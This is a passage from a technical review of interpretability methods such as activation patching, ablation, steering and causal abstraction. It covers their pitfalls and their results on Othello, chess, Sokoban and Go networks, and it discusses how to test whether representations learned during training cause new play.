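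Many studies would compare the edit with a random direction of equal length. This test is necessary but easy to pass. With 16,384 activations, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/128 with any given direction, so it has little effect on anything the policy head uses. A more demanding comparison uses the difference between the activations of two unrelated game positions, scaled to the same length, because the network's activations actually vary in that way.

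Patching needs a similar control. If the donor position has a queen under the same threat, the patch should not change the move, however different the rest of the board is. If unrelated donors produce the predicted move as often as relevant ones, the concept is not causing the change.

The result should also hold on positions not used to find the direction, because a search over thousands of activations can fit chance patterns, as a probe can. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, therefore tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, and found that DAS could overfit when its training sentences contained only a few names. In chess, the test positions should come from other games and preferably from other openings.

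Finally, the evidence is stronger if several kinds of intervention agree. Kshirsagar calls a single kind of intervention weak evidence because its result may reflect side effects, as the collapse in his experiment when activations were set to zero suggests. If patching in the danger information produces the safe move, ablating that information removes the move, and steering gradually changes the move's probability, it is much harder to find one side effect that explains all three results.

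### Later layers can make up for an ablation

Even a carefully controlled ablation can miss a representation that the network uses. Suppose a later layer holds a backup estimate of danger, b, and the policy head computes the log-odds as z₁ − z₂ − b. In normal play b is 0. When a researcher sets z₂ to 0 in the clean position, b rises to 3, so the log-odds stay at −2. The move doesn't change, although it normally depends on z₂.

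Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others that found this kind of backup behaviour in large language models. An unchanged move alone therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't use a concept.

One response is to hold the later activations at their original values during the ablation. With b fixed at 0, removing z₂ raises the log-odds to 1 and the network attacks. The ordinary ablation shows that the network can compensate for losing z₂, and the ablation with b fixed shows that it normally relies on z₂. But fixing b creates another artificial mixture of activations, so ablating z₂ and its backup together is a sensible check.

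### Can a patch create the pathway it seems to find?

A patch can also succeed along a direction that the network does not use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. From a number x, it computes three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first activation varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so the input reaches the output only through the third.

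Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two activations. The patch shifts both activations by 2 because the first one differs between the inputs. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the patch had changed the stored input, but the patch worked by switching on an activation that is normally zero.

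Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. In the task they studied, John and Mary go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the model should name Mary. They used DAS to find a direction inside one layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's log-odds in favour of the right name. After they took out the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, patching removed only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer increased the log-odds by 8%.

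Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in some ways that don't affect the next layer, so a faithful direction can also contain a part that has no effect. They apply the same test to the third activation of the tiny network, which does carry the signal. Removing the part with no effect changes the direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching 5 into 1 with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction fails the test.

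The faithful direction fails only if we leave the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, the output is 5 and the direction passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because the network has only one output and the effective parts of the two directions differ only in length. So, with or without rescaling, this test can't distinguish a faithful direction from a misleading one in the tiny network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the three activations can swap the roles of the two directions.

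The argument about GPT-2 has to rest on other evidence. Wu and colleagues note that patching along the directions found inside such layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that shifting almost half of the log-odds is a lot for one component, because several components usually share a task. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This result seems to be the best reason to distrust the original direction, since a layer with random weights has learned nothing about the order of names.

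Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at a bottleneck, a point that all the relevant information has to pass through. In AlphaZero, that means patching the activations after a block, not those inside it. When they did the equivalent in GPT-2, the learned direction scored 140.7%, or 127.5% after removing the part that the relevant later components can't read. Patching all the activations at that point scored 123.6%. The direction looks genuine, but by Tanyel and Ayvaz's argument, the extra 17 points over the full patch may come from how the direction was trained.

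### Activations that no position produces

The tiny network is one example of a general problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often create activations unlike any that the network produces by itself. Suppose all natural activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. If a patch combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1). Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the point lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle.

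Unnatural activations need not matter. If an edit produces activations z + δ, where δ is the unnatural part, and the next layer's weight matrix W satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(z + δ) = Wz and the next layer computes the same result as it would without δ. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a case pernicious if the edit activates a pathway that natural inputs leave unused, because the network may then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

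Rejecting edits that land far from natural activations may not filter out the misleading ones. Liu and Chen tested this safeguard by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, and switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance did worse than guessing at identifying these edits. If anything, these edits were closer to natural activations than the other successful ones.

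Checking what happens in later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This reliably identified hidden pathways that pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron was within its range and only the combination was unusual.

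The danger seems greatest when an algorithm searches for the most effective edit. When hidden pathways of the more visible kind were present while DAS trained, 81–100% of its successes in the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, about 30% of DAS's successes in a grammar task relied on unusual activity when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions that should carry the real signal. A direction found by an optimiser therefore needs more checking than one that comes from a simple difference between positions, but the objection is not a reason to dismiss every patch.

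### When the map does the work

DAS is part of causal abstraction, a broader approach to testing whether a simple algorithm describes what a network does. For chess, the algorithm might be "estimate the danger to the king, then defend if it is high". A researcher fits an alignment map that converts activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then changes the danger variable and converts the result back into activations. If the network's moves match the algorithm's predictions, the algorithm counts as a good description.

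Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that such experiments can succeed too easily. As Liu and Chen summarise the result, a sufficiently expressive map can align any network with any algorithm. In chess, suppose a layer records only where the pieces stand. A powerful enough map could estimate the danger to the king from that record. When the researcher changes that estimate, the map could return the activations of some other position in which the network happens to make the predicted move. Because the map estimates the danger, the experiment would succeed even if the network never did.

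The usual reply is to restrict the map. A linear map can rotate and rescale the activations, but it can't carry out a long calculation about the pieces. This helps, but Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the network performed its task, and they suggest that the map may have learned the task itself. A linear map, like a linear probe, will also miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

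The map therefore needs controls, as it does in stitching. A researcher could fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, and to an algorithm that the trained network is very unlikely to follow, such as one that defends its king when the danger is low. If the map does equally well in either case, its success with the original algorithm is not evidence of how the network chooses its moves.

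## What have interventions found in trained game-playing networks?

Researchers have edited the activations of networks for Othello, chess, Sokoban and Go, and the networks' moves mostly changed as predicted. Only the Go network learned by playing itself.

| Network | How it learned | What the edits changed |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | By predicting the next move in recorded games | The moves it predicts as legal |
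| Leela Chess Zero (the version studied) | By imitating the searches of an earlier Leela network | The prior for the best move in a puzzle |
| A Sokoban agent | By single-player reinforcement learning | The route it takes through a level |
| Leela Zero (Go) | By self-play | The prior for continuing a ladder |

None of these networks used search in the experiments.

### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

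Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out each disc's current colour requires replaying the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million lists of random legal moves. (A different team, also cited as Li and colleagues, ran the Gomoku experiments.) The network receives only the names of the squares played, never a board, and learns to predict the next move, whether or not that move is good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed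 from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

A probe with one hidden layer could read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. After layer 7 of 8, it was wrong about 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe was wrong about 26.2% of them in an untrained network. To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it:

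1. They chose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
2. At layer 4, they used gradient descent to adjust the activations towards ones from which the probe would read the new board. The probe itself stayed fixed.
3. They let the next layer compute its output and made the same adjustment there, and so on up to the last layer. Otherwise, later layers could restore the old disc from information that the edit had not touched.
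4. They compared the network's top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the edited board.

The score for each board is the number of illegal moves among the predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. On 1,000 boards that can occur in a legal game, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. Every illegal prediction takes the place of a legal one, so a board with any errors has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the edited boards had no errors. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

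An edit that only damaged the network would almost never produce exactly the right set of legal moves. Gradient descent can find edits that work through mechanisms the network doesn't normally use, as DAS sometimes does, but there was less opportunity for that here because it optimised only the probe's output, without using information about which moves the network should predict.

A network trained on random games isn't trained to prefer one legal move to another, so these results concern legality rather than good play. Li and colleagues also trained a version on human championship games. In each version, they edited the network's representation of the board one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of its top move fell. In the version trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. Many others mattered in the championship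 version, which suggests that its representation of the board also affects which legal move it favours. However, this evidence comes from a set of example positions rather than a measurement over many games.

### A readable board that the network does not use

Linear probes performed poorly in the original study, with error rates above 20% in every layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that this was largely due to the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for each, so encoding a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent is convenient.

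Suppose an activation is 1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The activation for a black disc is then 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no fixed weight on it can identify black discs on both players' turns. When Hazineh and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 90.8% in the first layer and 99.5% in the last three layers.

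They then tested where the network uses this information. From one position in a game, they took two possible next moves, which lead to different boards. They ran the network on the second move but edited one layer's activations to encode the board that follows the first. If the network uses the board encoded in that layer, its predictions should become more like those it makes after the first move. Over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game.

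Edits to the last two layers had no visible effect, although probes could decode the board almost perfectly from those layers. Hazineh and colleagues think the network has finished using the board information by the middle layers. A researcher who probed only the last layers of each checkpoint could therefore track a representation that doesn't influence the next move.

A one-layer network predicts legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe can recover most of the board from it, but here too, editing the network's representation of the board does not change the predictions as it should. The architecture may explain this, because the layer's output goes straight to a linear readout, with no later layer to work out which moves the board allows. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer behaved much like the full-sized one.

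### Near-zero errors with tensor-product probes

An ordinary set of linear probes has a separate direction for every combination of a square and a state, or 64 × 3 = 192 in total. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure that these directions share. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of the three states (mine, the opponent's or empty). From the network's activations, it computes a matrix B that records which state goes with which square. The score for square s being in state c is

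score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

The researchers change square s from state c to state d by adding rₛ(f_d − f꜀)ᵀ to B and converting the difference back into a change in the activations. This probe reads the board with 99% accuracy and has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

On 1,000 new positions, such edits brought the average number of errors close to zero, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. Edits with ordinary linear directions did about as well. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network uses its representation of the board, but doesn't show which description of that representation is better. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network computes tensor products.

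The near-zero figure also needs some caution. The researchers edited every layer and tried ten strengths for each edited square in each position, which gives 100 combinations for two squares. They seem to have counted the best result. If so, the experiment shows that almost every position has some strength that works, which is weaker evidence than a single strength that works in all of them.

### Does Othello-GPT have a model of the board or many local rules?

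The edits show that Othello-GPT uses information about the board, but they don't show how it works out the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. It may apply one general procedure across the whole board, or it may have learned thousands of narrow rules, each covering a few squares or a common sequence of moves, that together give a probe enough information to reconstruct the board.

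The results on boards that no legal game can reach are some evidence of generality, because the network can't have seen those boards in training and so can't have learned their legal moves case by case. But whether a move is legal in Othello depends only on the lines of discs that run out from its square, and each of those lines could have appeared in training even though the whole board could not. A network with a separate rule for each line would therefore pass the same test.

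The edits reveal even less about how the network works out the board, because they replace the result of that computation. The vectors that Lee and colleagues found for the squares provide indirect evidence about it. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are, compared with 24% when random codes for the same boards replace the network's activations. This geometry would be unnecessary if the network used a collection of unrelated rules, although rules for adjacent squares might produce some of it because they share inputs.

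The network may also change its method during a game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that near the end, when few continuations remain, it may rely only on "surface statistics", meaning correlations between moves. This would explain why their edits worked less well late in the game, but they did not test it.

Whether a network learns a general procedure or thousands of narrow rules affects how a change in its play can be explained. A network could learn a general procedure in a short stretch of training and start to predict legal moves all over the board. If it learned thousands of narrow rules instead, it would probably learn them at different times, and a smooth rise in a probe's accuracy would be an average over many small changes. No single new representation would then explain the improvement.

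### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, normally combines a network with search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without search to find out whether it had learned to look ahead. Their version had learned by supervised training on the searches of an earlier Leela network. They trained it a little further so that it no longer needed a record of previous positions, which made the board easier to edit.

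The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much the first receives from the second.

In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network plays the knight move because it has found the mate, its choice should depend on the activations for h4, although neither player moves there until the third move.

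To test this, they made a slightly altered version of each puzzle in which the winning move no longer works, for instance by adding a pawn. They picked alterations that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected a much weaker network, so that simple heuristics would tend to miss the difference. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered version.

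In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the squares of the first and third moves and the altered square, then found the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. This control is demanding because picking the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle inflates the average.

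They also found a head in layer 12 that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. Setting only the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. Zero is also a less artificial value here than for many activations, because attention weights are often close to zero.

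But this link seems to matter mainly in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the first move sacrifices a piece. These make up 83% of the puzzles. In the rest, cutting the link had less effect than cutting the other 4,095 links. Patching the third move's square had a similar but weaker effect when the first two moves went to different squares.

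Some attention heads have weights that follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. In the example, blocking the information that leaves h4 through the rook heads should prevent the network from computing what a rook on h4 could do. Jenner and colleagues blocked the corresponding information in puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, and the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information leaving a random square, had little effect.

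The same edits had similar effects on the value head's estimate of the chance of winning, as expected if the relevant computation takes place in the torso that both heads share. A probe also predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights.

These experiments are strong evidence that the network chooses its move partly using information stored at the squares of later moves, but weaker evidence that it works through a sequence of moves. It might instead have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces makes a rook on h4 dangerous, and stored that fact at h4. The researchers also selected 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, keeping those that Leela solves and a weaker network fails, so we can't tell how often Leela uses such information in ordinary positions.

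### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the same network, but used puzzles with solutions of up to seven moves, counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's fourth. Patching the fifth move's square affected the network's choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could still identify the seventh move's square, but with low accuracy.

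The size of the effect depends on how the moves relate to one another. Consider a player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move:

- If the reply lands on the same square as the first of these moves and the next move goes elsewhere, patching the next move's square has a strong effect.
- If all three moves go to different squares, the effect is moderate.
- If the player's next move lands on the same square as the reply, for example to recapture, the effect is weak.

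Cruz found the same ordering for moves 1, 2 and 3 as for moves 3, 4 and 5, and inferred that the network uses similar mechanisms at different depths. But the network seems to have separate mechanisms for different kinds of position. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in that layer matters more when it does not.

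The evidence on the opponent's moves is less clear. Probes can find the squares involved in those moves, but patching these squares has no significant direct effect when they differ from the squares of the player's own moves. The network may not use this information, or it may use it in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't reveal. Jenner and colleagues point out that the opponent's reply is usually obvious in their puzzles.

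Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where the network gives each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Cruz interprets this as evidence that the network considers both lines. The result isn't evidence that the network compares them, because the two first moves share nearly all of the probability, so making one less likely makes the other more likely. Cruz says the experiments can't determine whether the network plans or only recognises sophisticated patterns.

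### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, probes a reinforcement-learning agent that solves levels with four boxes on an 8×8 grid, without search or an explicit model of the game. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, which update their activations three times before every action.

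Linear probes can predict from these activations where the agent will go and which way it will push each box. A probe has a vector for each possible label of a square, such as "the agent will arrive from the left" or "the agent will never step here". To steer the agent, Bush and colleagues added these vectors to the activations of a chosen square.

The researchers designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. The routes were for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from random probes, scaled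 to a similar length.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors worked better in every layer, but the random ones also succeeded surprisingly often. For the agent's own route, the success rates of the five random probes had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points, so at least one random probe in layers 2 and 3 must have worked on more than half of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route can apparently be enough to send the agent the other way. The clearest evidence therefore comes from edits to the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations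 each, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

The agent's decoded plan also changed. In the example levels, the probes decoded a path along the long route after the edit, although the researchers had added a direction only at the start of that route. This suggests that the agent computed the rest of the new plan itself.

Bush and colleagues also compared the agent's representations with its behaviour during training. At each checkpoint from the first 50 million steps, they made two measurements:

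- How well the probes could predict the agent's future movements and pushes. The score was an average over all the labels, because "never" is correct for so many squares that plain accuracy would be misleading.
- How many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved if it had to stand still for the first five steps. This gives it 15 extra updates in which to think.

The two measurements were strongly correlated, and the agent reliably benefited from the extra time only when the probes could decode its plans well. In the finished agent, the decoded plans also became more accurate during the 15 extra updates, which would explain how the extra time helps.

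This link between representation and behaviour is more specific than the one in AlphaZero's openings, because many kinds of new knowledge could improve an opening, while an agent that acts only on habit should gain little from standing still. However, both measurements could have risen because the recurrent layers were learning to perform useful computation over many updates, regardless of what the probed representations contributed.

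### Reading ladders in Go

Leela Zero is a Go program that closely replicates AlphaGo Zero and learned entirely by self-play. Its strongest network has 40 blocks and 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) used this network to study ladders.

In a ladder in Go, the attacker threatens to capture some stones, the defender extends them to escape, and the attacker threatens them again. This continues diagonally across the board until the stones reach the edge and the attacker captures them all. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the ladder's path, the defender can connect to it and escape. To judge whether to start a ladder, the attacker has to notice a stone that may be far away.

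Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a breaker. The network gave the attacker's ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then ran the network on the position without a breaker, patched in activations from the position with one, and calculated

effect = (log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

where p is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the network responded as if the breaker were on the board.

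Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a fall in the typical probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. This patch replaced only 1,805 numbers, five for each of the 361 points on the board. The next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7%.

Channel 118 seems to carry information about a stone that could break a ladder, but it does not represent the ladder itself. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 stayed almost the same. Other parts of the network must therefore determine whether there is a ladder to break. The channel covers ladders in only one diagonal direction, and two of Du's collaborators found similar signals for the other directions.

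Du found that some other channels, which appeared to play out the ladder move by move, had no causal role in the network's judgement, so they are not evidence of internal search. The signal in channel 118 also forms too early to come from a long calculation. Information can travel at most two points per block in each direction, and the network detects the breaker almost as soon as information about it can reach the start of the ladder. Du concludes that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics.

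The explanation is still incomplete, because many channels help produce the signal. Du identified 154 combinations of block and channel that seemed important for it, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the effect of a breaker, compared with 79.9% for channel 118 itself.

### Why the play changed in training is a separate question

In all four games, the edits show what a finished network uses, not whether acquiring that information changed its play.

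Leela Chess Zero illustrates the difficulty. The network learned from the searches of an earlier version, which could find a knight sacrifice by trying it and discovering the mate. The training data would then have favoured the sacrifice before the new network represented the mating square, h4. The new network might have first learned simple cues for when to sacrifice a knight and only later used information about h4, or it might have been unable to find such sacrifices until it had that information. Cutting the attention link in the finished network could give the same result in both cases.

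Leela Zero may be the best network to study, because it learned by self-play and its play is known to have changed. According to Du, it could not read ladders at all a few years before the study. Du suggests examining earlier checkpoints to find when it gained the ability, but leaves this for future work.

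## How can a change during training be tested as the cause of new play?

To test whether acquiring a representation changed a network's play, researchers have to compare networks from different points in training or control what a network can represent while it learns.

Researchers can test whether a change during training caused new play by copying activations from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, blocking a representation during training, supplying it early, or finding and removing features that only the later checkpoint has. The best example of supplying a representation early comes from small networks that match labelled images, and the best examples of the other three methods come from language models. No published study seems to have used the last method, which depends on a tool called a crosscoder, on checkpoints of a self-play network. It is less certain whether anyone has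 tried the other three in self-play.

### Copying activations into an earlier network

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) copied activations between versions of a language model to find out why some kept track of objects better than others. Each prompt lists the objects in seven boxes, such as the apple in Box F and the computer in Box Q, and the model has to name the object in one of them. Llama-7B, the original model, gets 66% right, while two versions trained further on arithmetic get 82%.

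The team found 72 attention heads in Llama that match the whole model's accuracy when all other heads are fixed at their average outputs. Random sets of the same size scored close to zero. Some of these heads compute the right box's position in the list, some pass that position on, and others use it to retrieve the object's name. In the arithmetic-trained versions, the same heads alone reach 72–73% accuracy, so the further training seems mainly to have improved a mechanism that Llama already had.

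Prakash and colleagues ran Llama and an arithmetic-trained version of it on the same text to find out which step had improved. They replaced the outputs of one group of Llama's heads at a time with the outputs of the same heads in the arithmetic-trained version. Replacing the outputs of the fetching heads closed the whole performance gap between the models. Replacing those of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially.

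The fetching heads' outputs already contain the name of the object, so copying them may just give Llama the better model's answer. The result for the position heads is stronger evidence, because Llama still had to use the copied position to find the object.

The copied activations worked without conversion, although the two models could have encoded the information in completely different ways. It probably helped that further training had started from Llama's own parameters. Two self-play checkpoints 100,000 steps apart may be less compatible, so researchers should first align them with a map like those used to stitch one network's torso to another's head.

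As in stitching, though, no map can correctly place information that the earlier network never had. Choosing checkpoints from just before and just after the change in play should reduce this problem. Researchers can also test the map by copying something that both checkpoints represent, such as which stones touch. If the early network doesn't respond to that either, the map is faulty.

### A worked example with bridges in Hex

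The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a Hex network's prior favours the correct reply to an attack on a bridge on 30% of test boards at an early checkpoint and on 90% at a later one. For each place on the board, a researcher has found the direction along which the late network encodes that a bridge there is under attack. The researcher then edits both networks:

| Edit | Bridge direction | Unrelated direction |
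|---|---|---|
| Insert the late network's value into the early network | 42% | 31% |
| Remove the information from the late network | 50% | 88% |

The share of the improvement that the bridge information accounts for is then

by insertion: (42 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 20%

by removal: (90 − 50)/(90 − 30) = 67%

If we instead use the result for unrelated directions as the baseline for each effect, the shares are (42 − 31)/60 = 18% and (88 − 50)/60 = 63%. The controls change the shares only slightly, so something else must explain the large difference between the two shares.

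Insertion adds the bridge information to an early network, while removal takes it out of a late network whose other parts have also developed. Changing only the bridge information raises the early network's score by 12 points. Changing everything else raises it by 20, to the 50% that the late network scores without bridge information. These separate gains account for 32 of the 60 points between the early and late networks. The other 28 appear only when both have changed, so they are included in the effect of removal but not in the effect of insertion.

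The early network's later layers had probably not yet learned to use information about bridges. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in Pythia-1B, a language model. After 1,000 training steps, the model ranked "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". The fully trained model's readout ranked "are" higher when applied to the same final activations, so they already contained information about the right verb that the early readout did not use correctly.

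Errors in the edits could also make the two shares differ. A poor map between the checkpoints would make the insertion share too low, and damage to related information would make the removal share too high. If the early network already has some faint information about bridges, erasing all bridge information from the late network also removes more than training added between the checkpoints. Replacing the late network's value with the early network's would make the two edits comparable.

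The test also needs many boards. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* used 100 per concept. If 42% and 31% came from separate sets of 100 boards, the 11-point difference would have a standard error of almost 7 points. With 2,500 boards in each set, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

Even if researchers measure the share precisely, bridge information may merely have replaced an earlier habit between the two checkpoints. To test for this, they have to intervene while the network is learning.

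### Blocking a representation during training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a language model that learns by predicting missing words. During normal training, some of BERT's attention heads suddenly begin to focus on grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. Soon afterwards, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

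To find out whether the attention pattern causes the improvement, the researchers added a term to the loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L_words is the usual error in predicting words. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the words in a pair. A positive λ penalises such attention and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds, were:

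| Grammatical attention | Grammar score | General language score | Word-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.77 |
| Suppressed | 0.67 | 0.69 | 2.02 |
| Promoted | 0.74 | 0.59 | 2.39 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.75 |

When the attention pattern was suppressed throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar didn't appear. General damage from the extra term is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppressing the pattern also worsened the model's other scores, but promoting it worsened them even more and left the grammar score unchanged.

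The pattern seems necessary for the sudden improvement on the grammar test and for part of the final score. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is necessary for grammatical ability, which seems a little strong. Guessing would score 0.5 on the test, so the suppressed model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing. The researchers also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

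The timing of a block also matters. After a long suppression, the attention pattern never emerged as strongly as usual, even after the penalty was removed. Lifting the penalty at around 6,000 steps, in the middle of another rapid change, produced the worst models. A control network should therefore have a comparable but irrelevant block that starts and stops at the same steps.

A network can also get around a block by using another part of itself. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) show how easily this could happen in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The network has to give the matching image's label. It does this with induction heads, which are attention heads that find the matching image and copy the label that came after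 it.

One of the eight heads in the second layer became much stronger than the others. Removing it from the finished network lowered accuracy only to about 98%, and accuracy was also about 98% when it was the only head left in the layer. The team then retrained the network eight times from the same starting parameters, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one switched on. All eight networks learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full network. Someone who blocked only the strongest head during training and saw the network still learn the task might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need an induction head.

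For Hex, the block therefore has to cover bridge information wherever it appears. The stones are still in the input, so a later layer could recompute the bridges after they were erased from an earlier one. The researcher would need to erase the information after every layer, retrain probes regularly to check whether it had moved to other directions, and erase it there too.

A bridge can occupy 176 places on a 9×9 board, counting its three orientations. If each place has its own direction, erasing all of these directions would remove about a third of the 512 dimensions in each layer. Any loss of skill might then come from the network's reduced capacity.

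A better plan would be to block only a dozen of these places. If bridge information matters, the network should learn to defend the other bridges but not those at the blocked places, whereas general damage to the network should affect both groups. The two groups should contain equal numbers of bridges from the centre and the edge, because self-play may give the network more practice with some bridges than others.

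### Supplying a representation early

If a network is slow to defend bridges because it lacks information about them, supplying that information should make it learn to defend them sooner. Singh and colleagues ran this kind of experiment by clamping activations, or holding them at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the network learns.

They explain the idea with a model in which three quantities multiply. A simplified version has an output abc, a target of 1 and a loss of ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then increases a at a rate proportional to

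(1 − abc)bc

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. Clamping c at 1 raises it to about 0.1, and clamping b at 1 as well raises it to 0.9. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, because improving it alone hardly changes the output. The result is a long plateau and then a sudden improvement. A representation and its readout multiply in a similar way, so a network may need some of each before it can learn much more of either.

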